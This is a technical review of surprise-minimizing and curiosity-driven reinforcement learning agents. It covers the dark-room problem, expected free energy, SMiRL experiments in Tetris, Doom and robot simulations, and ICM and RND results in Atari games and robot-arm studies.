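The objection matters less for an artificial agent, because its designer must specify its expectations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) includes a distribution over preferred states or observations in its definition of an active inference agent (one built on Friston's theory). According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, without preferences, free energy is at its minimum when the agent's beliefs fit the world well. An agent could reach that fit in a dark room.

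### Expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues also reply to Sun and Firestone in *Curious Inferences* (2020), arguing that an agent has to understand the world to keep its surprise low far into the future. It should therefore leave the room and explore, even if this raises its surprise for a while. In their account, the agent comes to explore by choosing the policy with the lowest expected free energy.

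Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, write expected free energy as three terms. With p* for the distribution of preferred observations, the formula is

G(π) = −E[log p*(o)] − E[D_KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) )] − E[D_KL( q(θ | o, s, π) ‖ q(θ) )]

Here π is a policy, q stands for the agent's beliefs, and E is an average over what the agent expects to happen under the policy.

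- The first term is the expected surprise of the observations, measured against the agent's preferences. It is low if the policy leads to what the agent prefers.
- The second term subtracts the information the agent expects to gain about the present state of the world, such as whether there is food under a particular log.
- The third term subtracts the information it expects to gain about the world's rules, such as how often logs have food under them.

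For example, a mouse in a dark burrow might observe only whether it finds food. Its preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. The mouse already knows the rules, so the third term is zero. The table compares four options, in bits.

| Option | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow, where there is no food | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
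| Search a log with a 50% chance of food | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Go to a log with a 90% chance of food | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Go to a log that certainly has food | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The mouse's preferences are enough to make it leave the burrow, since staying has the highest expected surprise. If it had no preference between food and no food, every option would have an expected surprise of 1 bit. It would search the log with the 50% chance, because it would learn the most there. Once it had looked under all the logs, it would have no reason to choose eating over sitting in the burrow.

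*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that the first two terms can also be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the true state. The 90% log has no risk, because its outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly, and no ambiguity, because the mouse can see whether there is food.

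Schwartenbeck and colleagues use a simpler score that contains only the risk, applied to states instead of observations. Minimizing risk is the same as maximizing expected utility plus the entropy of the outcomes, where a state's utility is its log probability under the agent's preferences. An agent that likes several outcomes equally will therefore try to visit all of them. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. Minimizing risk differs from minimizing surprise because the entropy term rewards variety.

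### Does information seeking follow from avoiding surprise?

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that avoiding surprise does not mean hiding in a dark room. Ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Expected free energy is expected surprise minus information gain, which makes it a lower bound when the agent's inferences are accurate, so reducing it doesn't force surprise down. In the table, the mouse goes to the log with a 90% chance of food, although the certain food has a lower expected surprise.

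Millidge and colleagues then apply the ordinary definition of free energy to the future, and call the result the free energy of the future (FEF). It differs from expected free energy (EFE) in one place:

FEF = E[log q(s | o) − log p*(o, s)]

EFE = E[log q(s | π) − log p*(o, s)]

FEF uses the agent's belief about the state after seeing the observation, and EFE uses its belief before seeing it. The average difference between the logarithms of these two beliefs is the information gain, so EFE equals FEF minus information gain. In the table, adding the information gain back to EFE gives the expected surprise, which ranks the certain food first. Millidge and colleagues also rewrite FEF so that information gain appears as a cost, and conclude that an agent minimizing FEF would explore as little as possible. In their view, EFE rewards information because its definition includes that reward, not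 because avoiding surprise requires it.

Three of the four people who wrote *Curious Inferences* also wrote this criticism. Yet *Curious Inferences* says that the information terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics, and cites *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* for the different ways of writing them. The two positions are partly compatible. The criticism treats each future time step separately, and Millidge and colleagues suspect that deriving the best exploration would require linking the steps, so that what the agent learns now can help it later. The verbal argument in *Curious Inferences* is about this link, and it could be right for some environments even if the formula doesn't follow from it.

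Later work has mostly clarified what must be assumed to derive expected free energy from ordinary free energy. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as explicitly constructed to produce information seeking. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues derive it from ordinary free energy by adding what they call epistemic priors to the agent's model. These priors favour policies that keep many future states open and lead to informative observations, so the derivation assumes a preference for information. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four common versions of the formula. It finds that the setting which yields all four has no known justification, and that only two can be derived in the setting that does have one.

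### Preferences, learned models and long horizons

*The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark-room problem as several related concerns rather than a single argument. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "minimizing surprise" to mean three different things.

An agent that minimizes surprise under fixed preferences acts whenever its observations depart from what it prefers. If it prefers light, it may switch on a lamp or walk to a brighter room, so whether it changes its surroundings depends on what the preferences describe and which option is easier. Surprise in this form works like an ordinary reward, and a designer can turn any task reward r over a finite set of outcomes into preferences by making the preferred distribution p* proportional to eʳ. The agent then has as much reason to control its environment as it would under the original reward.

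An agent that learns its model from experience has reason to preserve only what has become familiar. It can settle in the dark room if its surroundings are stable. If something keeps disturbing them, the agent has a reason to stop the disturbance or get away from it, and getting away is often easier, as in the lamp example.

An agent with a long horizon will accept surprise now to have less later. But if the dark room will stay dark, leaving it adds surprise now without reducing it later. Exploration helps only if something will eventually disturb the room, or if the agent has preferences and needs to learn how to satisfy them. Sun and Firestone add that *Curious Inferences* never specifies whether the horizon is a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also note that people replay favourite songs from which they have nothing left to learn. The information terms in expected free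 energy give an agent a reason to leave the room, but they reward it for learning about its environment, not for keeping it in order.

SMiRL uses a learned model and sums the reward over an episode, but it has no preferred distribution and no reward for information. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that it therefore can't use Friston's answer to the dark-room problem, and that it avoids the problem by being limited to unstable environments. For their own reward, they removed the preferences from expected free energy and kept the information gain about rules. They had to add a penalty for unpredictable transitions, which the standard formula doesn't contain, to make the agent favour calm surroundings once it had learned those rules.

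A designer can still give SMiRL something close to a preference by choosing the state in which each episode begins, because the first few states determine what is familiar to the agent. An agent that starts in a dark room learns to expect darkness. Tetris starts with an empty board, and an agent that keeps clearing rows keeps the board nearly empty.

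## Experiments with surprise-minimizing agents in disturbed environments

The main experimental test of surprise minimization is the SMiRL study, which Berseth and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2021. They put the agent in video games and simulated robot bodies where disruptions occur even if it does nothing, such as blocks piling up, enemies attacking or the ground moving. They chose these environments because "mere inaction" would earn the reward in a quiet one. They also argue that researchers usually test agents in unrealistically static environments, while the real world is full of disturbances such as weather, accidents and other agents.

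### The algorithm

Each training episode runs as follows:

1. The agent's memory of the episode starts with only the first state.
2. The algorithm fits a probability distribution to the states in memory.
3. The policy chooses an action. Its inputs are the current state, the parameters of the distribution and the number of steps taken so far.
4. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives the log probability that the distribution gave to that state.
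5. The algorithm adds the new state to the memory and returns to step 2.

At the end of each episode, the algorithm updates the policy and erases the memory. The policy therefore improves over thousands of episodes, but almost nothing is familiar at the start of each one. The reward in step 4 uses the distribution from before the algorithm added the new state to the memory. Otherwise every new state would count toward its own familiarity, especially early in an episode, when the memory holds few other states.

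The distributions are simple. In Tetris, the probability that a square is filled is the share of the episode's boards on which it was filled. For camera images and robot joints, the algorithm fits a separate bell curve to each number in the observation, which gives the reward

r = −Σ ( log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² )

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the i-th number over the episode so far. The agent earns more reward if its past states have varied little, which keeps σᵢ small, and if the new state is close to their average.

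### Four moves of Tetris

The Tetris board in the study has 4 columns and 10 rows, and each piece consists of three squares. At each move, the agent picks a column and one of four orientations for the piece. An episode lasts 100 moves.

Suppose the first four pieces are all straight. Filling a square that has never been filled would produce infinite surprise because its probability of being filled would be zero, so this example keeps every probability between 1% and 99%. The board starts empty, and the agent lays the first piece flat across columns 1 to 3 of the bottom row. Each of the three filled squares had a 1% probability of being filled, so each adds 6.6 bits of surprise. The 37 empty squares add about half a bit between them, bringing the total for the board to 20.5 bits. Each of the three filled squares now has a probability of 1/2 in the agent's distribution.

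The agent could stand the second piece upright in column 4. This completes the bottom row, which disappears, and the piece's other two squares drop down. The third and fourth pieces, laid flat in columns 1 to 3, each complete a row with one of those squares, so the board is empty after four moves. Alternatively, the agent could lay every piece flat on top of the last one and never fill column 4. The table gives the surprise of each move in bits.

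| Move | Clearing rows | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 30.6 |
| Total | 45 | 101 |

The second move saves the agent only 6.6 bits at first, but it makes the next two moves much less surprising. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) describes two ways to earn the reward. The agent can go to states that are already familiar, or to states that will make its later states familiar. Berseth attributes the agent's more complex behaviour to the second way. In Tetris, the distribution gradually comes to favour boards with blocks only in the bottom row, which gives the agent a reason to keep clearing rows.

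### Why the policy needs the distribution and the time

The same move on the same board can earn different rewards. In the example, laying a piece flat on the empty board had a surprise of 20.5 bits on the first move. If the agent clears the board in four moves and then lays a piece flat in the same way, the surprise is only 8.5 bits, because the agent has seen that board before.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the policy's input contains everything needed to predict the next reward. A policy given only the board couldn't distinguish the first move from the fifth, or learn that staying in an unfamiliar state makes it familiar. With the distribution's parameters as an extra input, the reward depends only on the policy's input, its action and the next state of the environment.

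The agent needs to know the time because a new state changes the distribution less as the memory grows. If a square was filled on two of four boards, filling it again raises its probability from 50% to 60%. If it was filled on 25 of 50, filling it again raises its probability only to 51%. The time also determines how many steps remain for an initially surprising change to reduce later surprise, as with the distant lamp switch.

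For images, Berseth and colleagues also tried fitting the distribution to the output of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, instead of to the pixels. One episode provides too little data to train a VAE, so they trained it across all episodes and restarted only the distribution for each new one. The reward for the same behaviour drifts as the VAE's weights change during training, and the policy doesn't receive those weights as input. Berseth and colleagues report that this did no harm in practice and that the VAE often made learning faster.

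### Results in the games

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two curious agents, ICM and RND, and with an "oracle" trained on the real task reward. ICM is rewarded when it predicts poorly, and RND is rewarded when it sees unfamiliar images. In the 2019 version of the study, the game results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

In Tetris, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to play almost perfectly. By the end of training, it never let the blocks reach the top and did about as well as the oracle. ICM and RND built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing them, and their game scores fell as training went on.

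In **TakeCover**, the agent can only move left or right while distant enemies throw fireballs at it. SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs almost as well as the oracle, and did better with the VAE than without it. The curious agents again got worse with training.

In **HauntedHouse**, enemies chase the agent through a building, and the agent sees only the area near it. The enemies can't enter a safe room on the far side, but the doors on the way there change position every episode. Searching for the doors exposes the agent to unfamiliar surroundings, so a short-sighted surprise minimizer would stay where it was. With the help of a novelty bonus based on visit counts, the trained agent accepted more surprise early in the episode and had much less later. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't itself encourage exploration, and an agent that has never been in the safe room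 has no evidence that the room is quiet.

### Results with a simulated robot

The robot tasks use a simulated humanoid that moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of joint rotations and the velocities of its body parts. Tumbling produces irregular combinations of these numbers, so a fall is surprising. Most of the results are averages over three training runs.

- On the **cliff**, the robot starts at the edge in a random pose, moving forward at 1 metre per second. It learned to brace itself and stop at the edge.
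- On the **treadmill**, the ground carries the robot backwards at 1 metre per second. It learned to jump forward, which kept it on for longer, but it had difficulty learning to walk until the researchers added the ICM reward.
- On the **pedestal**, random forces push the robot while boxes of various sizes hit it. It learned to keep its balance on the narrow platform.

Berseth and colleagues measured the share of episodes in which the robot fell. They counted a fall if any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground, or if it ended up at least 5 metres below the platform. An agent that found stability by lying down would score badly. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tasks. The curious agents instead learned to jump off the edge in the cliff task and roll around on the belt in the treadmill task.

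These are good results for an agent with no task reward, but most of them don't show control of the environment. The robot controls its own body, the Doom player avoids fireballs without stopping the enemies, and the agent in the haunted house escapes the danger. The agent produces order outside itself only in Tetris, where it cannot leave or look away. Full rows also disappear in Tetris, which gives the agent a convenient way to create order.

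### Choosing what is familiar

A designer can influence the kind of order the agent creates by putting states into its memory before the episode begins. Berseth and colleagues did this in Tetris with pictures of a box and a checkerboard, and the agent built boards that resembled each one. A checkerboard is awkward to build from three-square pieces and less tidy than an empty board, but the agent built it because the picture in its memory had made it familiar.

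They also used SMiRL to teach the humanoid to walk. One agent was rewarded only for walking at the right speed. Another received the SMiRL reward as well, and it fell less during training and learned faster. A third agent, which started each episode with eight 256-timestep examples of walking in memory, fell even less.

An experiment in DefendTheLine, another game based on Doom, also combines the two kinds of reward. Enemies advance on a player who has limited ammunition and earns one point for every step survived. Agents learned faster with SMiRL added to these points than with ICM or RND added, or with the points alone. Shooting enemies has a lasting effect, but the survival points also reward it. The experiment therefore shows that surprise minimization can help an agent learn a suitable task, but it doesn't show that surprise minimization alone would have led the agent to shoot.

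### What happens when the agent dies

In Tetris, the episode continues after the blocks reach the top. The board resets, and the memory keeps all the earlier boards. The agent's reward is the log probability of the board, which can't be positive. If the episode ended when the blocks reached the top, the agent would avoid the surprise of all the remaining moves, and its best policy might be to die as quickly as possible.

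Resetting the board creates a different incentive, since it gives the agent an orderly board without any work. Suppose again that all the pieces are straight. An agent that stacks them upright in one column reaches a height of nine rows in three moves, and the fourth piece triggers a reset. If it repeats this throughout the episode, the fraction of time each square is filled stabilizes, and the agent's average surprise approaches about 7.9 bits per move. An agent that repeats the four-move clearing pattern approaches about 4.2 bits, while one that keeps laying pieces flat in three columns until the board is full approaches about 21 bits.

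Clearing rows is therefore better than dying on purpose, but dying quickly is much better than letting the board fill slowly. This makes the Tetris result more convincing in one respect, because the agent stopped dying even though the reward includes no penalty for it. The result still depends on the reset rules. If a reset left a few random blocks behind, dying would be less attractive, and if clearing rows were harder, dying might become the best option.

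Bell-curve models can have the opposite problem. When observations vary very little, the log of the probability density is positive, so the agent receives a positive reward for every further step. If death ends the episode, the agent then has a reason to stay alive that is unrelated to order. Survival time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether rewards are typically positive or negative and what happens after death.

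### Where the entropy gap predicts failure

The entropy gap between a trained agent and random play gives some idea of where surprise minimization should work. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered entropy far more than RND raised it, so an agent can remove a lot of disorder but add little. In Berzerk, a game about moving through mazes full of robots, RND raised entropy far more than SMiRL lowered it. A surprise minimizer has little to gain there, so it may learn to do almost nothing.

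The gap is limited as a predictor because it can be measured only after an agent has been trained in the environment. A small gap could also mean that the agent failed to learn. Entropy depends on how many numbers describe the state and how the model treats them, so entropies are easier to compare within one game than between games.

Hugessen and colleagues designed two small environments to test both sides of the prediction. In Butterflies, the agent moves around a grid where butterflies fly at random, and it can remove them by catching them. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it can look for an exit. Their surprise minimizer caught butterflies but stood still in the maze, while a surprise maximizer, trained with the reversed reward, found the exit and avoided the butterflies. In the maze, the minimizer's entropy was only slightly below that of random play, and the maximizer's was far above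 it. In the larger version of Butterflies, the minimizer's entropy was far below that of random play, and the maximizer's was only slightly above it.

In the smaller version of Butterflies, the surprise-minimizing agent lowered entropy by about as much as the surprise-maximizing agent raised it. Hugessen and colleagues explain that butterflies are about as hard to avoid as to catch in a small space. Both agents were skilful, but only the minimizer made a lasting change to the environment.

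They also trained agents on Tetris. The surprise-minimizing reward worked better than a reward for clearing rows, probably because it gives the agent feedback on every move, while several moves can pass without a cleared row. This supports the original Tetris result, although Berseth worked on both studies.

### A weaker result in an independent rerun

In 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar compared a reward of their own with several other methods in the smaller versions of both environments. They ran SMiRL 15 times in each environment, with its published settings. The table gives average results for four of the agents. The maze figure is each agent's best success rate during training.

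| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

The maze result is clear and matches the dark-room prediction. The butterfly result is less favorable to SMiRL than the earlier study was. Furutanpey and Dustdar simulated policies that move without regard to where the butterflies are, and these caught 2.45 per episode. SMiRL caught only slightly more, 2.71, so many of its catches may have happened by chance as it moved around. RND, which seeks novelty, caught more than SMiRL.

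Hugessen and colleagues' surprise maximizer, by contrast, avoids butterflies, perhaps because it seeks a different kind of variety than RND does. The maximizer is rewarded for varied states within one episode, so every live butterfly is useful to it. RND is rewarded for images unlike those it has seen over the whole of training, and images with only a few butterflies left are rare at first. Furutanpey and Dustdar found that each catch led their own agent, whose novelty count includes the number of butterflies remaining, to states it had seldom visited. The same could be true of RND.

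If so, a curious agent can also learn to remove moving objects while their absence is still new. A surprise minimizer has a lasting incentive to remove them, because a grid with fewer butterflies stays more predictable. But Furutanpey and Dustdar averaged catches over training, and in their experiment the curious agent caught more butterflies by that measure.

### The choice of state and the reset

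The agent's behaviour depends heavily on what its model includes. Berseth and colleagues note that including or excluding a kind of observation changes what surprises the agent, and suggest that designers could use this to specify tasks. In the Doom games, for example, the model receives images reduced to 10 by 13 pixels. A distant fireball hardly changes such an image, while an explosion close to the player changes much of it. The low resolution may therefore have made being hit more surprising than being shot at. With a sharper image, the enemies' movements might have contributed more to the agent's surprise, and hiding from view might have reduced that surprise more than dodging.

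Most of the environments also give the agent the full state, or an image that contains nearly everything important, so the agent can't avoid disorder just by looking elsewhere.

Erasing the memory after every episode matters just as much. Early in training, the humanoid robot falls in most episodes. If the distribution covered all of training, falling would be among the most familiar events, and the reward would encourage it. Restarting the memory avoids this because episodes usually begin with an undamaged player or a robot that has not yet fallen. An agent that ran without resets would have to learn which states are normal from whatever happened to it. Berseth and colleagues leave lifelong surprise minimization to future research.

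### Adding SMiRL to a controller for office energy use

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied the method to the more practical problem of pricing electricity in an office. An office can save money if its workers use less electricity when it is scarce and the price is high. In their simulation, each step is one day. A controller receives the utility's hourly prices and sets its own prices for the workers, who adjust their consumption in response. The controller's main reward depends on the cost of the energy they use.

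Arnold and colleagues added a weighted SMiRL reward to this cost-based reward. The state was the workers' consumption in each hour of the day, so the controller received more reward if people used energy in a familiar daily pattern. With a weight of 0.12, it reached its best cost after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 for the same algorithm without SMiRL. Both controllers ended with the same cost reward, but consumption varied less from day to day with SMiRL. A weight of 0.01 made no noticeable difference, and weights of 0.25 or more gave worse results than leaving SMiRL out.

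Unlike the Doom player or the humanoid, this agent stabilizes something outside itself, the behaviour of simulated people. The stability it produced was not entirely desirable. Every day, the workers moved much of their consumption to just before the expensive period. This was cheap and predictable for the building, but if many buildings did the same, the grid would have a new peak. Arnold and colleagues attribute the peak to the simulation's main reward, which doesn't penalize it. The surprise-minimizing reward doesn't penalize it either, because a peak at the same time every day is not surprising.

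The evidence for faster learning is limited. Arnold and colleagues selected the best weight after trying several, and the shaded bands in their graphs show variation between steps, not between training runs. Real office workers also behave less regularly than simulated ones, and might respond differently to a controller that tries to keep their behavior regular.

### A predator maze in which it did not help

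*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning agents with eight mice. The mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them if it got close. The agents did the same task in a simulation, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught, and could detect the predator only when it was in view. By the researchers' measure, the mice paused near the entrance before going in on about 28% of runs, while the standard agent never did.

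Han and colleagues added a penalty based on SMiRL, expecting it to make the agent more cautious. The agent's routes hardly changed, and it still didn't wait at the entrance. They suggest that the penalty failed because it treated every surprise alike, including the surprise of escaping to safety. They also tried penalizing the agent for being in situations where the estimated values of the available actions varied widely. When they combined this penalty with extra training on encounters with the predator, the agent waited in about 32% of runs.

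Han and colleagues did not test the original method directly, because they replaced the probability of a state with the agent's forecast error. The agent therefore had no particular reason to return to familiar places as long as it could predict unfamiliar ones. Their printed formula also adds −log p to the reward, which would reward the agent for surprise, although they describe the term as a penalty. This may be only a notation error.

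Even a faithful version might not have led the simulated mouse to wait. The office controller could make its observations steadier by changing its prices, and the Tetris agent could do so by clearing a row. But the mouse could not stop the predator, and waiting by the entrance would not have made the predator more predictable. Running straight to the goal ended the episode after seven steps on average, which prevented any further surprise.

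## Experiments with curious agents in video games and simulated bodies

A surprise minimizer can earn its reward in a quiet environment by doing nothing, but a curious agent can't, because its reward shrinks as its surroundings become familiar. Most of the games and simulations in which researchers have tested curiosity are fairly quiet. Enemies follow simple patterns, objects stay where they are, and new scenes appear only if the agent finds them.

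### How ICM and RND compute their rewards

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, developed the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) for agents that learn from images. They wanted the agent to be curious about the effects of its own actions and about things that can affect it, such as another driver's car. They wanted it to ignore things that do neither, such as leaves moving in a breeze. At each step, ICM works as follows:

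1. An encoder network turns the images before and after the action into two lists of 288 numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. The encoder learns features that make this guess easier.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared error of that prediction:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

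Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η scales the reward. The leaves don't help the inverse model guess the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. But if a car's approach doesn't help either, the features can leave out the car too. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list this as a possible weakness of the method in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

ICM therefore makes the agent curious about what it can affect. However, the agent is rewarded for failing to predict the effects of its actions, not for producing those effects, so it earns nothing by pulling a lever once it can predict what the lever does.

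Random network distillation (RND) bases its reward only on how unfamiliar an image is, not on the agent's actions. The reward is the squared difference between the output of a fixed random network (the target) and that of a network trained to copy it (the predictor). The reward for an image falls as the predictor trains on similar images.

If the predictor became a perfect copy of the target, the reward would disappear even for new images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues checked for this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), using handwritten digits. They trained predictors on images of zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. A predictor's error on new images of that other digit was larger when it had seen fewer examples of it, so the error works as a rough visit count.

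### Playing without a score

For the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two tasks with simulated bodies and two 3D mazes. The reward was the error in predicting the next image's features, as in ICM. They compared the features that ICM learns with raw pixels and with features from a fixed random network and a VAE.

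The agents never saw the score or received a signal that a game had ended. Withholding that signal matters because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that receives one point for every step it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity.

The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with ICM's features and in 70% with random features. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly. Random play is a low standard, but in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the game score. In a few games, a curious agent can do worse than random play, and Burda and colleagues suggest Atlantis and Ice Hockey as possible examples.

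In Mario, the results depended heavily on training. The agent of Pathak and colleagues crossed just over 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It never got past a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Because it always fell in, it had no evidence that there was anything on the other side. In the large-scale study, training lasted about 100 times longer. With 2,048 copies of the game also running at once instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

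The agents also learned to control simulated bodies and balls. One learned to intercept and strike two balls with a paddle, which Burda and colleagues describe as juggling. A four-legged "ant" with eight joints learned to move in a way that resembled walking. In two-player Pong, curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, and their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to their actions.

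As a curious agent trained on Pong against the computer, its games got longer but its score stopped rising. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximizing the number of bounces rather than points.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the skulls

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a dangerous underground maze, collecting keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and an agent that acts at random seldom leaves the first one. In the RND study, Burda and colleagues trained agents without using the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run they found 21.

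These agents did better when their future reward continued past "game over". Burda and colleagues explain this with a player called Alice, who wants to try a difficult jump toward what may be a secret room. If her future reward drops to zero when she dies, she may be too cautious to try. In reality, she would lose only the time it takes to replay the earlier part of the game.

Agents trained on both the RND reward and the game's own points scored 8,152 on average. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 from the points alone, and the average human scores 4,753. Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began playing near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore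 rare in the agent's experience.

The agents rarely planned far ahead. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. The final room is behind two of the doors. To finish, the agent has to walk past two easier doors and save its keys. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the novelty reward for saving the keys was too small to outweigh those points.

### Why curiosity produced skill

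Burda and colleagues offer two explanations in the large-scale study. One is that game designers keep human players interested by having progress bring new scenes, so a reward for novelty partly matches the score. In Breakout, the player earns points by knocking out bricks with a ball, and each brick removed makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and so harder to predict.

The other explanation is that death returns the agent to a part of the game it already knows. Suppose an agent earns a novelty reward of 1/√N for a scene it has seen N times, and it has seen the opening scene 10,000 times and its current scene 100 times. The opening scene earns 0.01, the current one earns 0.1, and a scene it has never reached would earn 1. The agent therefore loses reward by dying, even though nothing penalizes death. If it sees every reachable scene 10,000 times, each earns 0.01 and it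 no longer has a reason to stay alive.

A surprise minimizer can instead benefit from a restart, such as a board reset in Tetris. Curious agents could also learn to seek death in a game that started each new life in an unfamiliar place.

The large-scale study supports the second explanation better than earlier work did, because its agents received no end signal. The first Mario agent's reward stopped at death, which gave it a reason to survive whether or not the start of the game was familiar.

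The explanation from game design is harder to test, since the researchers didn't change the design of any game. It fits the failure of curious agents in Tetris, where the most varied boards are the messy ones. A direct test would alter a game so that its novel scenes lie away from the goal, and see whether the agent's score falls.

### Control, or a way to reach new scenes

Some of these behaviours have lasting effects outside the agent. The Breakout agent removes bricks, Mario kills enemies, and the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge takes keys and opens doors. But each effect also gives the agent access to something new. Pathak and colleagues explain that Mario learns to fight because an agent that dies early sees little of the game. Dodging an enemy serves that purpose just as well as killing it. A surprise minimizer that had to stay near the enemy, however, would have a reason to kill it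 even if dodging were easy.

The skulls are a clearer case because an agent that repeatedly jumps over one has excellent control of its own body but doesn't change how the skull moves. The danger is useful to the agent because it provides rare images.

The long rallies in Pong are harder to classify, because the agent influences the ball continuously and keeps it from leaving the court. Burda and colleagues measured how long the games lasted, but not how varied the ball's path was. A rally that repeats the same few shots could last as long as one that keeps changing. An agent rewarded for prediction error has a reason to avoid shots it can already predict, so the changing rally seems more likely, at least while the agent is still learning.

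### Skills that appear and disappear

If curious agents control their environment only to find something new, they should stop once the novelty is gone. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained without points had their best games when they interacted with objects, and four out of five runs in the best setting reached 6,700 points this way. But the scores were not consistently high, because the agents had no reason to repeat interactions that had become routine.

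*Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) contains the most detailed record. A simulated robot arm with two cubes in reach trained for 100,000 episodes of 20 seconds each, with prediction error as its only reward. The table describes one training run.

| Episodes | What the arm was doing |
|---|---|
| About 15,000 | Handling mainly the red cube, with the first sustained lifting |
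| About 25,000 | Picking up a cube reliably without the help of the sloping walls |
| About 40,000 | Carrying cubes long distances at a lower height, and out of the workspace |
| About 70,000 | Balancing cubes on their edges and corners |
| After 80,000 | Moving both cubes at once |

Curiosity kept the arm manipulating the cubes throughout, but did not make it favor any particular arrangement of them for long. Lifting the cubes added height as a dimension in which the model's predictions could be wrong, and once those predictions improved, the agent moved on.

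A simulated humanoid in the same study learned to balance, walk, stand on one foot and sit down, and later returned to walking with quicker turns. It spent about its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. Groth and colleagues attribute the balancing to the simulator ending an episode whenever the hips tilted more than 15 degrees, which meant that falling cut off all further reward.

The researchers also saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. A new agent that could draw on five copies from the middle or later part of the first 30,000 episodes learned to lift the red cube much sooner. It did about as well as an agent trained on a hand-designed sequence of practice rewards. The skills were therefore useful, but curiosity alone did not preserve them.

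An agent can also lose skills without gaining new ones. Pathak and colleagues moved their Mario agent from the first level to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 units without further training. After they trained it there on curiosity for another 1.5 million iterations, the average fell to 98. Because the agent couldn't get past a difficult point and everything before that point was familiar, it received almost no reward, and its policy slowly degenerated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

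For agents that have a task, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends curiosity rewards that fall to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a permanent bonus can pull the final policy away from the task. An agent with no task has no other reward to learn from when the bonus fades. Both 2018 studies by Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of its spread, which partly offsets the decline. This can keep the agent learning from small remaining differences in novelty, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to preserve anything.

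### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 intrinsic rewards in simulated bodies, a robot kitchen and Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. Each agent first explored without a task while learning a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The researchers then used that model to train a new policy for a task.

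Rewards based on prediction error, novelty or disagreement between several models did best overall, ahead of rewards for reaching varied states and for learning distinguishable skills, though no single reward was best everywhere. When the input was measurements of a simulated body's joints, many agents that had not practiced the task did as well as an agent trained on it. In Craftax, which the agents saw as images, the best reached only 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task.

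The benefit in Craftax became much clearer once the agents trained on the task. After 500,000 steps of this training, the best curious agent scored 15.8, while an agent starting from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent's reward, called Never Give Up, multiplies RND's novelty score by a second score for novelty within the episode. But newer methods are not always better. Across nine settings, rewarding plain prediction error in the world model's own features produced an average gain of 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for ICM and 20.1% for RND.

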